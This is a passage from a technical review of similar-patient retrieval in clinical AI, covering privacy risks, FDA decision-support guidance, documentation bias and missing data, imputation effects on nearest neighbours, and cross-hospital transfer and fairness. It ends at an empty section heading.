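A similar-patient explanation shows one person's medical history to people who have no part in that person's care. Fang and colleagues propose removing identifying information from the database, and their application lists the neighbours without names. But a detailed timeline can still identify someone. In the study's data, 1,588 patients had all three conditions. If their ages follow the clinic's overall pattern, roughly 50 of them were 59, like Patient #10,845. An HbA1c of 10.1% and the date of the first insulin prescription would probably narrow these 50 down to one patient.

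Fang and colleagues want doctors to tell each patient a similar patient's story. The clinic serves a single district of about 350,000 people, so the two patients could know each other. Using local cases makes the similar patients more relevant, for the reasons Fang and colleagues give, but also easier to recognise.

Designers can make a record less identifying by giving an age band instead of an age, intervals instead of dates, and only the events relevant to the comparison. Each change removes information a clinician might have used to dispute the match. Summaries such as "four of ten similar patients had the outcome" reveal far less about any one person, but they leave the clinician with no histories to read. One compromise is to show everyone the summary, let only clinicians open individual records, and log who opens them.

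### What American regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. Since 2016 the law has excluded some decision support software for health professionals, on four conditions. One is that the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device under the FDA's oversight. The guidance now in force, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. It is not binding, and it recommends giving the clinician:

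- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

A list of similar patients meets part of this. The FDA names comparison with a reference database as one way to show how the software's logic applies to a patient. Its closest example is a program for people with chronic lung disease that shows a patient's average daily steps beside those of people of similar age, disease severity and demographics. But that program also shows the doctor what the inputs are, how it analyses them, and how many days of data are missing.

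Showing doctors similar cases would probably not be enough to satisfy the FDA. One of its failing examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because the doctor can't see which inputs it uses, how the cases break down by site, ethnicity or breast density, or which variables influenced the recommendation. Showing ten similar patients would not provide any of this information. Another program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails partly because users can't open the full study reports and partly because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient. If the FDA treated retrieved patients in the same way, doctors would need access to the patients' records, which privacy protections tend to restrict.

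When a separate program finds the similar patients after the prediction, as in Hou and Wang's display, even a doctor who reviews those patients carefully has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

Many clinical sequence predictors count as devices whatever explanation they give. The FDA considers that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a critical, urgent recommendation, and that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device however good its list of similar cases is. So does software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rates and oxygen levels. ProtoEEG-kNN would also remain a device because it analyses a signal from the body, even though anyone can recompute its prediction from ten recordings. The Singapore application comes closer to qualifying as a non-device, since it predicts over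 five years from ordinary clinical data, but doctors may leave its fields blank, and the screen would have to show which inputs were missing.

Separate federal rules govern what suppliers of certified record systems must disclose about the AI in their products. A recent rule dropped some of these requirements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*. Epic has said it will keep giving its customers the documentation.

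## What happens when patients are documented differently?

A patient's record depends on the staff who keep it as well as on the patient. It contains a potassium result because somebody ordered the test, or a line about smoking because somebody asked. Two people with the same illness but different doctors can therefore have very different records, and a search for similar patients compares only the records.

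How often patients are tested varies a great deal. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly intensive-care records of 40,336 patients. For 25 of the 26 laboratory variables, more than 90% of the hours had no value. The median gap between laboratory measurements was five hours, and the longest was almost two weeks. Researchers call this uneven timing irregular sampling. In the Mayo Clinic data that *SafeImpute* (2026) describes, the share of missing tests also changes between visits by the same patient.

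In the Czech cancer notes that Zelina and colleagues studied, the drug list may be headed "Medication", "Drugs" or just "M", and about 40% of note sections have no heading. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* reports that clinicians differ in how they record patients' social circumstances, and that some feel uncomfortable asking about them. An empty field may therefore mean that the patient has no social problems or that nobody asked. According to *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*, providers may also choose more or less specific billing codes for the same condition.

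Templates and copying add text that contains little information about the patient. A template inserts stock phrases such as "no fever, no chest pain", so notes from one clinic can share much of their wording even when the patients have different conditions. Embeddings don't always capture the negation in such phrases. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" may have highly similar embeddings.

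Copying notes changes how much each problem counts. Suppose a doctor writes a note about a patient's pneumonia, copies it into the file on each of the next three days, and writes a new note about a stroke on the fifth day. If a program averages the embeddings of the five notes, the pneumonia note makes up 80% of the result, compared with 50% if the doctor had written one note on each problem. This might change which patients are the nearest neighbours, even though the patient's condition is the same.

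### What a missing test can reveal

Informative missingness means that whether and when staff recorded something gives information about the patient or the care. In *Artificial Intelligence for early detection of circulatory shock in ICU patients* (2026), for example, an index of how well the lungs take up oxygen was missing for 70% of patients without shock. It was missing less often in patients with the various types of shock, but still for more than 40%.

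The best-known evidence comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), a study of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests (86%), having had the test at all was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. The study also compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. Among the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction, timing did better than the result for 118 (68%).

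Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even if their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so the time of the test reflects their worry. Patients who had a cholesterol test were more likely to survive than those who didn't, probably because doctors order it at routine check-ups.

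Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models. Some of the timing effect may be biological, since certain blood values change over the day. Lactate was one of the exceptions to the general pattern, as the test's result predicted survival better than its timing did, though the two together predicted it best.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict without test results. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, and gave a neural network only basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the hospital's list of charges for the first day. The charges show, for example, that staff ordered a troponin test (for heart damage), but not the result. The table compares the model's AUROC with published results for models that had the full record.

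| Outcome | Charges, no results | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from only two hospitals and had 24 hours of data. The charges model had data only until midnight, which meant half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. Charges also include routine care, so they reflect more than doctors' suspicions. Still, a model can achieve most of the published performance using only what staff did.

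### Neighbours who were worked up alike

If staff actions carry this much information, a search can match patients on them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but the model may still report a high risk because she ordered the test. A similar-patient search on the same data could return other patients who had the test, including some who had the condition. Those patients would seem to be independent evidence of risk, even though the search matched them to hers because she had suspected the condition and ordered the test.

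The opposite error is to separate patients who belong together. *Quantifying surprise in clinical care* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in a model that processes a hospital stay one event at a time. Every patient starts with the same embedding, and each recorded event moves it. If one of two equally ill patients has hourly blood tests and the other has daily ones, their embeddings will take different paths. The model can also process only 1,024 tokens, which may not cover the whole first day for a closely monitored patient.

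The effect may be smaller than this suggests. Burkhart and colleagues found that events the model predicted to be unlikely tended to move the embedding more, and that they could delete some of the most predictable events without making predictions worse. But they didn't check whether the nearest neighbours stayed the same.

Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026) offer evidence on a much larger scale in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*. They trained embeddings on the hospital diagnoses of 7.4 million Austrian patients. The main direction of variation in the embeddings tracked age, illness and hospital use together. Among patients of similar age, sex and risk according to a standard illness score, those to whom the embedding gave unusually high risk had an average of 5.1 earlier hospital visits, compared with 3.2 for those given unusually low risk.

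In the high-risk group, 60.6% of patients died in hospital or developed diseases in two new categories within five years, compared with 48.6% of the low-risk group. Ledebur and colleagues conclude that the embedding captures more than hospital use, which seems right. But each visit is another chance to record a diagnosis, so two frequent visitors may resemble each other partly because they visit often.

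A doctor's worry is useful information for a forecast, but two patients who worried their doctors equally need not have the same illness.

### One missing lactate

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and a level above about 2 millimoles per litre is a warning sign. Suppose the index patient's level is 4.0, but nobody measured it. The program fills in 1.5, a typical value in its training data. Patients D and E in the case base match the index patient equally well except for lactate, which was 4.1 in D and 1.5 in E.

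| Lactate used for the index patient | Distance to D | Distance to E | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, 4.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | D |
| Filled in as 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | E |
| Placeholder, −1 | 5.1 | 2.5 | E |
| Left out | 0.0 | 0.0 | Tie |

With the filled-in value, the program returns patient E and reports a perfect match on lactate. E's tissues were getting enough oxygen, but those of the doctor's own patient may not be.

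Filling in missing data with a single typical value is common. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found 93 studies that filled in missing data, and 45 of them used a simple summary of the variable.

A better estimate may come closer to 4.0, but Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that there is a limit. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect a high level, so tested patients don't represent untested ones. When ordering depends on the level in this way, the record alone cannot be used to determine how lactate is distributed among untested patients. Tests that staff perform on everyone avoid this problem.

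Shahin and colleagues also examine placeholders such as −1 for missing values. A placeholder is clearly not a measurement, but it makes the lactate column also record whether the test was ordered. Two untested patients then match perfectly on lactate, even if one went home well and the other died before blood could be drawn.

The effect of filling in missing readings also depends on what the search compares. *Beyond the Model* (2026) filled gaps in 24-hour series of vital signs using nearby readings from the same patient, and each patient's average hardly changed. This would barely affect a search based on daily averages, but it might affect one that compares the series hour by hour. Filling in could distort either search for a patient with no readings at all.

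### How often does the top match change?

In *When Imputation Changes the Nearest Neighbor*, Shen (2026) measured how filling in missing readings affects which past case is most similar, using road traffic data rather than patient records. Each series is one afternoon of speeds at one sensor, in 48 five-minute slots, and the search is for the most similar earlier day at the same sensor. Shen started with complete afternoons, so that the true nearest day was known, and removed readings in patterns copied from real sensor failures. The median pattern had six missing slots. Shen then filled the gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across each one.

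With the L1 distance and 1,000 queries per dataset, the top match changed in 32.8%, 24.9% and 20.7% of queries on the three datasets. Filling each gap with the sensor's historical average for that time of day changed the top match more often, in 33% to 43% of queries.

These percentages don't apply to hospitals. Traffic sensors mostly fail for reasons that have little to do with the traffic, while doctors leave out tests for reasons connected with the patient. Hospital records also have far more gaps. Siddappa and colleagues' data were missing 71.9% of values, while Shen's were typically missing an eighth of each afternoon. No comparable test of nearest neighbours on patient records seems to exist yet.

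The closest clinical evidence is about alerts. Siddappa and colleagues filled in missing values in the same intensive-care records in nine ways, trained the same type of model on each version to predict sepsis, and flagged the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk. They also tried a model that accepts missing values. When they carried the last measurement forward, the list of flagged patients differed from the lists for the other filled-in versions by about four patients in ten. Many of the remaining methods had statistically indistinguishable AUROCs, yet their lists differed by roughly one to three patients in ten. Most of the disagreement concerned patients who never developed sepsis. There is little reason to expect neighbours to be more stable than these lists.

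### Encoding what is missing

Designers can give the model the pattern of measurement as an explicit input. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) adds the time since the last observation, the number of observations so far, the share missing and the recent frequency of observations. Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*, instead pass only the measured values to the part of the model that builds the embedding. On the newer Boston data, their model reached an AUROC of 87.7 for predicting death in intensive care, compared with 86.4 for a model that marks each gap with a special token. Performance fell when they filled in the gaps in a second dataset before training.

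This is probably the best choice for prediction, but it can make neighbours harder to interpret. A constructed example in *Finite-Sample Hausdorff Bounds and Hadamard Sensitivity for Regressions with MNAR Covariates* (2026) groups 13 patients by which of their values are missing, and the groups match the patients' three hospitals. Recording habits can also change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. A new tick would then no longer suggest concern about a patient, although a tick in an older case still would.

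A display could at least report the two kinds of resemblance separately, for example by showing that a neighbour matches on 12 measured results and on nine tests that neither patient had. The doctor could then see what the match is based on, although this wouldn't fully separate illness from care, because the illness affects which tests doctors choose.

### Comparing only shared measurements

If the program leaves out any measurement that either patient lacks, it doesn't have to invent values. In the lactate example this produces a tie, which accurately reflects the available data. But the program then has to compare distances based on different amounts of evidence. If it averages over the measurements two patients share, a patient whose only shared measurement is a normal temperature can rank as more similar than one who nearly matches on 20 results.

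Requiring a minimum number of shared measurements prevents this, but it favours heavily tested patients, who tend to be sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Those in the second-sickest of the usual categories for living patients had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. A case base restricted to well-documented patients could therefore make a fairly healthy person's prospects look worse than they are.

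### Standardising notes

Zelina and colleagues trained a model to label the untitled sections of each note and grouped headings with the same meaning, so that a comparison of medication used only sections about medication. This seems to help some methods and not others. Average agreement with clinicians rose from 0.24 to 0.30 with one type of embedding and their order-free matching method, but fell from 0.30 to 0.29 with a combination of embeddings.

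Having a language model rewrite every note in one style, as was done with MED-COPILOT's cases, is more thorough but riskier. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that the models left out some medical concepts and added others, so a doctor who reads a rewritten case should be able to open the original. Rewriting also cannot recover symptoms that were never recorded.

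Training can also make an embedding less sensitive to gaps in the record. Ledebur and colleagues made two copies of each patient's history, deleted some diagnoses and visits from each at random, and trained the model to place the two copies close together. A patient with one unrecorded diagnosis should then be placed near where she would have been if it had been recorded. But staff don't omit things at random, so this training only partly solves the problem.

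### Flagging matches that could change

Shen's method checks whether a match would survive every possible way of filling the gaps. The user sets a lowest value *ℓ* and a highest value *u* for each missing reading. For two candidates *a* and *b*, the program then calculates the worst case for *a*. With the L1 distance, and apart from a constant factor, this is

*Γ*(*a*, *b*) = Σₜ max[*φ*ₜ(*ℓ*ₜ), *φ*ₜ(*u*ₜ)], where *φ*ₜ(*v*) = |*v* − *a*ₜ| − |*v* − *b*ₜ|

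If a reading was recorded, *ℓ* and *u* both equal it. If *Γ* is negative, *a* is closer than *b* whatever the missing values are. If *Γ* is negative for every other candidate *b*, the program certifies *a* as the nearest neighbour.

In the lactate example, suppose the missing value could be anything from 0.5 to 15. The worst case for D is a low lactate, which puts D 2.6 further away than E. The program can certify that D is closer only if D is more than 2.6 closer than E on the other features. Here the two are equally close on those features, so the program can't certify either patient as closer. It could still report that D is closer if the lactate is above 2.8 and E is closer if it is below, and a blood test would show which is true.

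On the traffic data, Shen could certify 22.6%, 27.7% and 33.3% of the top matches. None of these changed when interpolation filled the gaps, while 31% to 42% of the uncertified matches did. The same approach can certify a label instead of a particular neighbour. A hospital version might establish that the nearest patient survived without establishing which patient is nearest. In either case, the certificate means only that the answer is stable, and the nearest patient may still be a poor match.

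Several limitations make this method hard to use on a ward. It assumes that the stored cases have no missing readings, but patient records almost always have some. It also compares readings at fixed times, so it doesn't cover time warping. Finally, it is useful only when few readings are missing. On one traffic dataset, when 13 to 24 of the 48 readings were missing, the program typically left about half of the stored days as possible nearest matches.

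Learned embeddings are harder still, because the formula applies only to distances between the readings themselves. A designer could fill in the missing readings at random many times and see whether the neighbours change. This would expose many unstable matches, but it can't guarantee that the remaining matches are stable. Shen tried 1,000 random fillings with a more complicated distance than L1, in cases where candidates were almost equally close, and 6% to 16% of the matches that passed were unstable.

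## What happens when records come from different hospitals and populations?

American laboratories usually report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, while many others use micromoles per litre, so a value of 2.0 in an American record can be the same result as 177 in a European one. A program that compares the numbers without converting the units will treat two patients with the same creatinine level as very different.

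Unit mistakes can happen even within one hospital's data. A table in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020) gives the median glucose in the older Boston intensive-care records as 121 millimoles per litre, about twenty times the normal level. The number only makes sense in milligrams per decilitre. A designer who knows the right unit can convert the values, but most other differences between hospitals are harder to remove.

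### Codes, record types and years

American hospitals use the same diagnosis codes because they need them for billing, but they often use their own codes for tests and drugs. *Privacy-Preserving Predictive Modeling* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes this pattern in the older Boston data.

Local codes can make a search return the wrong patient. Suppose every patient has four standard diagnosis codes and six local codes for tests and drugs. A patient at another hospital with the same illness and care shares only the four diagnosis codes with the index patient, so the overlap measure from TRACER gives 4/16, or 0.25. A patient at the same hospital with a different illness might share one diagnosis code and five codes for routine tests and drugs, which gives 6/14, or 0.43, so the search returns this patient instead.

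Sorting the codes by hand is a lot of work, since Deasy and colleagues counted 4,862 event types in the Boston data alone. They avoided it by replacing each number with the tenth of the data it falls into, as ETHOS does. If each hospital computes its own tenths, this also removes the unit problem, because converting a value doesn't change its rank. But the same tenth then stands for different values at different hospitals. A creatinine of 1.6 is at the 75th percentile in the Boston data but could be ordinary in a hospital that specialises in kidney disease.

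Records also mix structured data, notes and signals in different proportions. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, warns that when one embedding covers all of them, the dominant type can leave the others with almost no influence. This can also happen simply because one type is represented by more numbers. If 768 numbers from the notes are joined to 32 from the laboratory results, and all vary about equally, the notes account for 96% of the average squared distance between patients.

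The length of a patient's record can also affect which patients appear similar. The main direction in Ledebur and colleagues' Austrian embeddings partly follows hospital use, so a sick woman who has a short record because she just moved to Austria may be placed near healthy people. However, that direction explains only 12% of the variation, so the rest of the embedding might still separate her from them.

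Even one hospital's records change over the years. In the older Boston data, the hospital used one bedside record system, CareVue, and then another, MetaVision. If the two systems have different names for heart rate, a model that builds its vocabulary from names will treat heart rate as two unrelated measurements, and patients will tend to match others from the same period. Treatment also changes, and a neighbour from 2003 may have died of something doctors now treat better, so a display should at least show the year.

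### Neighbours who share a hospital instead of an illness

An encoder can often infer the hospital from local codes, testing habits and the wording of notes, even if the hospital isn't an input. If identifying the hospital helps with the training task, for example because one hospital admits sicker patients, the embedding will probably contain that information.

Researchers who work with microscope images of tissue have a direct measure of this. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) takes the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and computes

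*R* = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

A neighbour that shares both the class and the centre counts on both sides. The version in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) leaves such neighbours out:

*RI* = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* is the number of neighbours with the same class from a different centre, and *OS* is the number with a different class from the same centre. An image with 12 *SO* neighbours and 28 *OS* neighbours scores 12/(12 + 28) = 0.3. A model scores close to 0 when the neighbours mostly share the image's hospital but not its disease. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) also concludes that embeddings of tissue slides carry information about the institution, most explicitly in the encoder built for whole slides.

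No equivalent count seems to exist for patient records, although it would need only each neighbour's diagnosis and hospital. The closest result comes from a single hospital, where Xiang and colleagues plotted their embeddings of intensive-care stays and saw two separate clusters. In one, 97% of the patients came from the cardiovascular unit, and in the other, 80% came from the medical unit. The two units treat different illnesses, so the split could reflect differences in the patients, in staff routines, or both.

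Huang and colleagues measured retrieval across simulated hospitals. They built an embedding for each patient from the medical concepts in the notes and found pairs of patients who were each other's closest match. They then put the two patients in each pair in different hospitals and trained a separate embedding model for each hospital. With separate models, the patient who should have ranked first had an average rank of about 1,036.

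Most of this failure has nothing to do with how hospitals differ. Training involves random choices, so even two runs on the same data give embeddings that point in different directions. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by using concepts that occur at both sites as anchors. After centring both sets, they looked for the rotation *Q* and scale *k* that bring each anchor *y*ᵢ as close as possible to its counterpart *x*ᵢ:

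minimise Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *kQy*ᵢ‖²

After this alignment, the average rank was about 1.35. But both "hospitals" were random halves of one database, with the same doctors and the same kinds of patients, so real hospitals would be harder to align.

### How well do models transfer?

Recent tests of whole prediction models at new hospitals have had mixed results. Earlier versions of the intensive-care forecasting model in *ICare-DT* (2026) were trained on the multi-hospital eICU data and tested on the older Boston data without further training. They predicted death with an AUROC between 0.762 and 0.808, which improved after further training on Boston patients. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), which predicts complications from blood tests, had a median AUROC of 0.740 on its own test patients and did less well elsewhere. Its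 AUROC for kidney disease, one of the outcomes that transferred best, was only 0.694 and 0.668 in two outside datasets.

Some models perform almost as well at a new hospital as at the one that supplied their training data. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.887 at the training hospital and 0.884 at a second one. In later years the figures were 0.881 and 0.879, although transfer was not uniform across all three hospitals in the study. Recognising self-harm in a nurse's note probably depends less on local habits than predicting death from a pattern of tests does.

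In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their model on 815,092 patients from British general practices and tested it on 53,599 patients from other practices with different record software. The correct future code was among the model's top five predictions 62% to 64% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 37% for the best model that generates events one by one. This is a good result on unfamiliar practices, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to them.

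Models with good average accuracy can also disagree about individual patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compared the hourly scores that models from two institutions gave the same patients. The median correlation between the two institutions' scores was 0.54 for Boston patients and 0.59 for Emory patients, compared with at least 0.90 for models from the same institution. For roughly one patient in seven or eight, the correlation was negative, so one model's risk score tended to rise when the other's fell. The study did not compare which similar patients the models would retrieve, but models that disagree this much about a patient would probably retrieve different ones.

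### Too few patients like this one

Combining hospitals is attractive because close matches run out quickly. Suppose a case base holds 100,000 patients and the search uses yes-or-no traits, each of which half the patients have, independently of the others. The expected number of exact matches on *m* traits is

100,000 / 2^*m*

| Traits | Exact matches in 100,000 patients |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98 |
| 20 | 0.1 |
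| 30 | 0.0001 |

With 20 traits, about nine patients in ten have no exact match. The search still returns ten neighbours, of whom, on average, about two differ from the index patient on at most one trait and the rest differ on two, which may be acceptable. With 40 traits, even the nearest patient typically differs on six or seven. More data help only to a limited extent. A database of 310 million patients, the size of Epic's, would contain about 300 exact matches on 20 traits but only 0.3 on 30.

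Real traits are correlated and unevenly distributed, so some patients have many more matches than others. Suppose six chronic conditions each affect 10% of people. If the conditions were independent, a patient with none of them would have about 53,000 exact matches in a case base of 100,000, and a patient with all six would have 0.1 on average. Chronic diseases tend to occur together, so the second figure is too low, but it would still be much smaller than the first. Patients with rare diseases also have few matches. A condition that affects one person in 1,000 leaves 100 candidates, and also matching on five traits that each split patients in half leaves about three.

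A ranked list hides these problems because it always has a top match, however poor. For example, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* studied 1,522 children with heart disease from a London children's hospital, many of whom had rare and complex conditions. The average cosine similarity was 0.724 for the top match and 0.720 for the top ten, so the ranking hardly distinguished them. The top match scored an average of only 0.23 out of 1 on agreement of the primary diagnosis, which is lower than a doctor would expect from a patient labelled "most similar".

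Showing the doctor the distance between this child and the closest match helps only if she can compare it with the distances for other patients. She would be able to judge whether the child is unusual if she also saw that the match was closer than the best match for 90% of the hospital's patients, or further away than the best match for 95% of them.

### Translating the records

A common data model gives hospitals one structure and vocabulary for their records, so each local code has a shared equivalent. In the ten-code example, a perfect translation would raise the overlap with the patient at the other hospital from 0.25 to 1. But Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* that such standards standardize the format but don't ensure that a model's input stays predictive at a new site. For example, two hospitals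 can use the same code for lactate but order the test for different reasons.

Another approach is to learn which codes correspond across institutions. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) places codes from American and French institutions in one embedding space and mentions finding "patients like me" across sites as an application. Its two main analyses group patients and predict their risks, so they provide only indirect evidence about finding similar patients.

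Ji and colleagues replace codes and numbers with text. A language model summarises 48 hours of intensive care, much as a doctor would at a change of shift, and a second model turns the summary into an embedding. They trained predictors on Swiss or Boston patients and tested them at a third hospital system. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death.

| Input | Trained at the test site | Trained on Swiss data | Trained on Boston data |
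|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly grid, gaps filled with averages | 0.842 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Embedding learned from the numbers (TSDE) | 0.890 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| General time-series model (TimesFM) | 0.658 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Text in a fixed template | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language model's summary | 0.890 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The summaries transferred best but still lost a lot of accuracy. The fixed template predicted death almost as well, so most of the benefit may come from using text in any form, although the summaries were clearly better for predicting length of stay. The grids are a weak baseline, since their score of 0.50 is no better than guessing and the earlier versions of *ICare-DT* did far better on a different transfer.

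When Ji and colleagues embedded the full record as text without summarising it, the results were often the best within a hospital and mostly the worst across hospitals. The extra detail seems to be largely specific to each hospital, and a search for similar patients using those embeddings could easily match them on it. Summaries are probably the better basis for a shared case base, though nobody has checked which patients they retrieve as neighbours. Summaries also lose information, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly what is lost.

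Separate encoders for each type of record, as in DAS-Net, let a designer control how much weight the notes get relative to the laboratory results, and a display could report similarity for each type. Zheng proposes also training each encoder to keep similar patients together within its own type of data, so that no type dominates the comparison. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing. Even with this training, separate encoders wouldn't remove the effects of a hospital's habits from the notes or the test results.

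### Staying within one hospital, or one recording

The simplest way to avoid mismatched records is to search only the hospital's own patients. Their records use the same codes, and their outcomes reflect the care that the index patient will get. But this leaves fewer patients to search. A hospital with 5,000 stored patients would have about five exact matches on ten traits, instead of 98.

A local case base may also have no patients with the illness. Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting every patient with a given diagnosis from one simulated hospital. Predictions of that diagnosis from the remaining similar patients were no better than guessing. Searching the other hospital's patients gave useful predictions only after the embeddings were aligned. A reasonable compromise is to search locally first, search elsewhere only when the local matches are poor, and label any matches that come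 from elsewhere.

Javadov, Garibov and colleagues (2025), in *RAxSS*, restrict the search much further, to a single recording. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the skull to find where a patient's seizures start, and the model judges whether each electrode's channel lies in that zone. It cuts the channel into short windows, makes a prediction *p*ₖ for each, and combines them:

*p̂* = Σₖ *α*ₖ *p*ₖ, where *α*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/*τ*) / Σₜ exp(*s*ₜ/*τ*)

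Here *s*ₖ is the average similarity of window *k* to the ten most similar windows in the same channel, and *τ* sets how strongly similarity affects the weight. Javadov and colleagues justify the restriction mainly by noting that the method needs no labels from other patients or hospitals and exposes nobody else's data.

The neighbours explain why a window got its weight, but they come from the patient's own recording and have no later outcome that a doctor could learn from. Each window is 1,024 readings long and starts only five readings after the previous one, so a window's closest neighbours can be almost the same stretch of signal. A brief discharge that resembles nothing else in the channel could also get less weight than the background.

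Retrieval made little difference to accuracy. The two versions of RAxSS had AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.798, compared with 0.804 for the method they extend, which weights all windows equally instead of using retrieval. The recordings came from four American centres, but Javadov and colleagues split them by channel rather than by centre, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do at a new centre.

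### Refusing to retrieve

A program can also leave out patients who are beyond a set distance from the current patient. Some evidence suggests that distance is a useful warning. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) measured how much each patient differed from the patients used to build a prediction model and tested the model on one hospital at a time. Prediction error rose with dissimilarity at every hospital, though more steeply at some than at others.

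The Norwegian back-surgery system in *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* sets limits on individual features. A neighbour must be the same sex as the index patient, within five years of their age, and within five points of their score on a 100-point disability scale. The search found 50 such neighbours for 97% of the test cases. Surgeons can easily understand and dispute these limits, unlike a cut-off on an embedding distance. Such a cut-off would also have done little to separate good matches from bad ones for the children with heart disease, because both had nearly the same cosine similarity.

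Any limit will exclude some patients more than others. Patients with many chronic conditions are the most likely to have no matches, and their doctors may want help the most. Showing no matches is still more informative than showing ten poor ones, provided the doctor is told why there are none.

### Are neighbours equally close for everyone?

Patients from a group with few cases in the case base may get less similar neighbours than the majority do. The back-surgery study is a rare attempt to check this. It used a registry that covers all 41 Norwegian hospitals offering spine surgery, with 18,377 operations for a slipped disc and 24,540 for a narrowed spinal canal. Distances to the nearest cases were similar across age, education, native language and sex, except that younger patients with a narrowed canal had somewhat more distant neighbours, presumably because the condition mostly affects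 older people.

This is somewhat reassuring, but a distance reflects only the features used to calculate it. The 22 features include age, sex and education but not native language, so a non-native speaker can have 50 very close neighbours who all grew up speaking Norwegian. The registry also excludes patients whose language barriers prevent them from consenting, so the non-native speakers in the test probably have fewer language difficulties than those excluded.

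The omission could matter, as the study's separate prediction model suggests. That model uses the same features, and it underestimated how much non-native speakers would improve. Its mean error on the disability score was −4.3 points for non-native speakers with a narrowed canal, compared with 0.3 for native speakers. The researchers consider the model fair because these differences are smaller than the score's measurement error of about six points. That standard is reasonable for one patient, but a consistent error in one direction across a whole group is more concerning than random error of the same size.

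The neighbours' outcomes could have the same bias, and comparing distances would not reveal it. A better test would compare each group's actual outcomes with those of its neighbours. Adding native language to the distance measure might also help. It would probably increase the distances between non-native speakers and their neighbours, but those distances would more accurately reflect how few comparable patients the registry holds.

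## What happens when values, outcomes or labels are wrong?

Suppose a nurse types the index patient's first creatinine as 1.9 instead of 1.0. The number looks plausible, but the search now returns patient A, whose creatinine really was 1.9 at the start, instead of patient B, who had just lost kidney function.

When a recorded outcome is wrong, the search can still find the right patient but show the wrong result. If patient B died at home a month after discharge and the hospital never heard about it, the screen lists B as a survivor. Other labels are judgments, such as whether a brain recording shows a seizure, and specialists often disagree about them.

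### Wrong measurements and times

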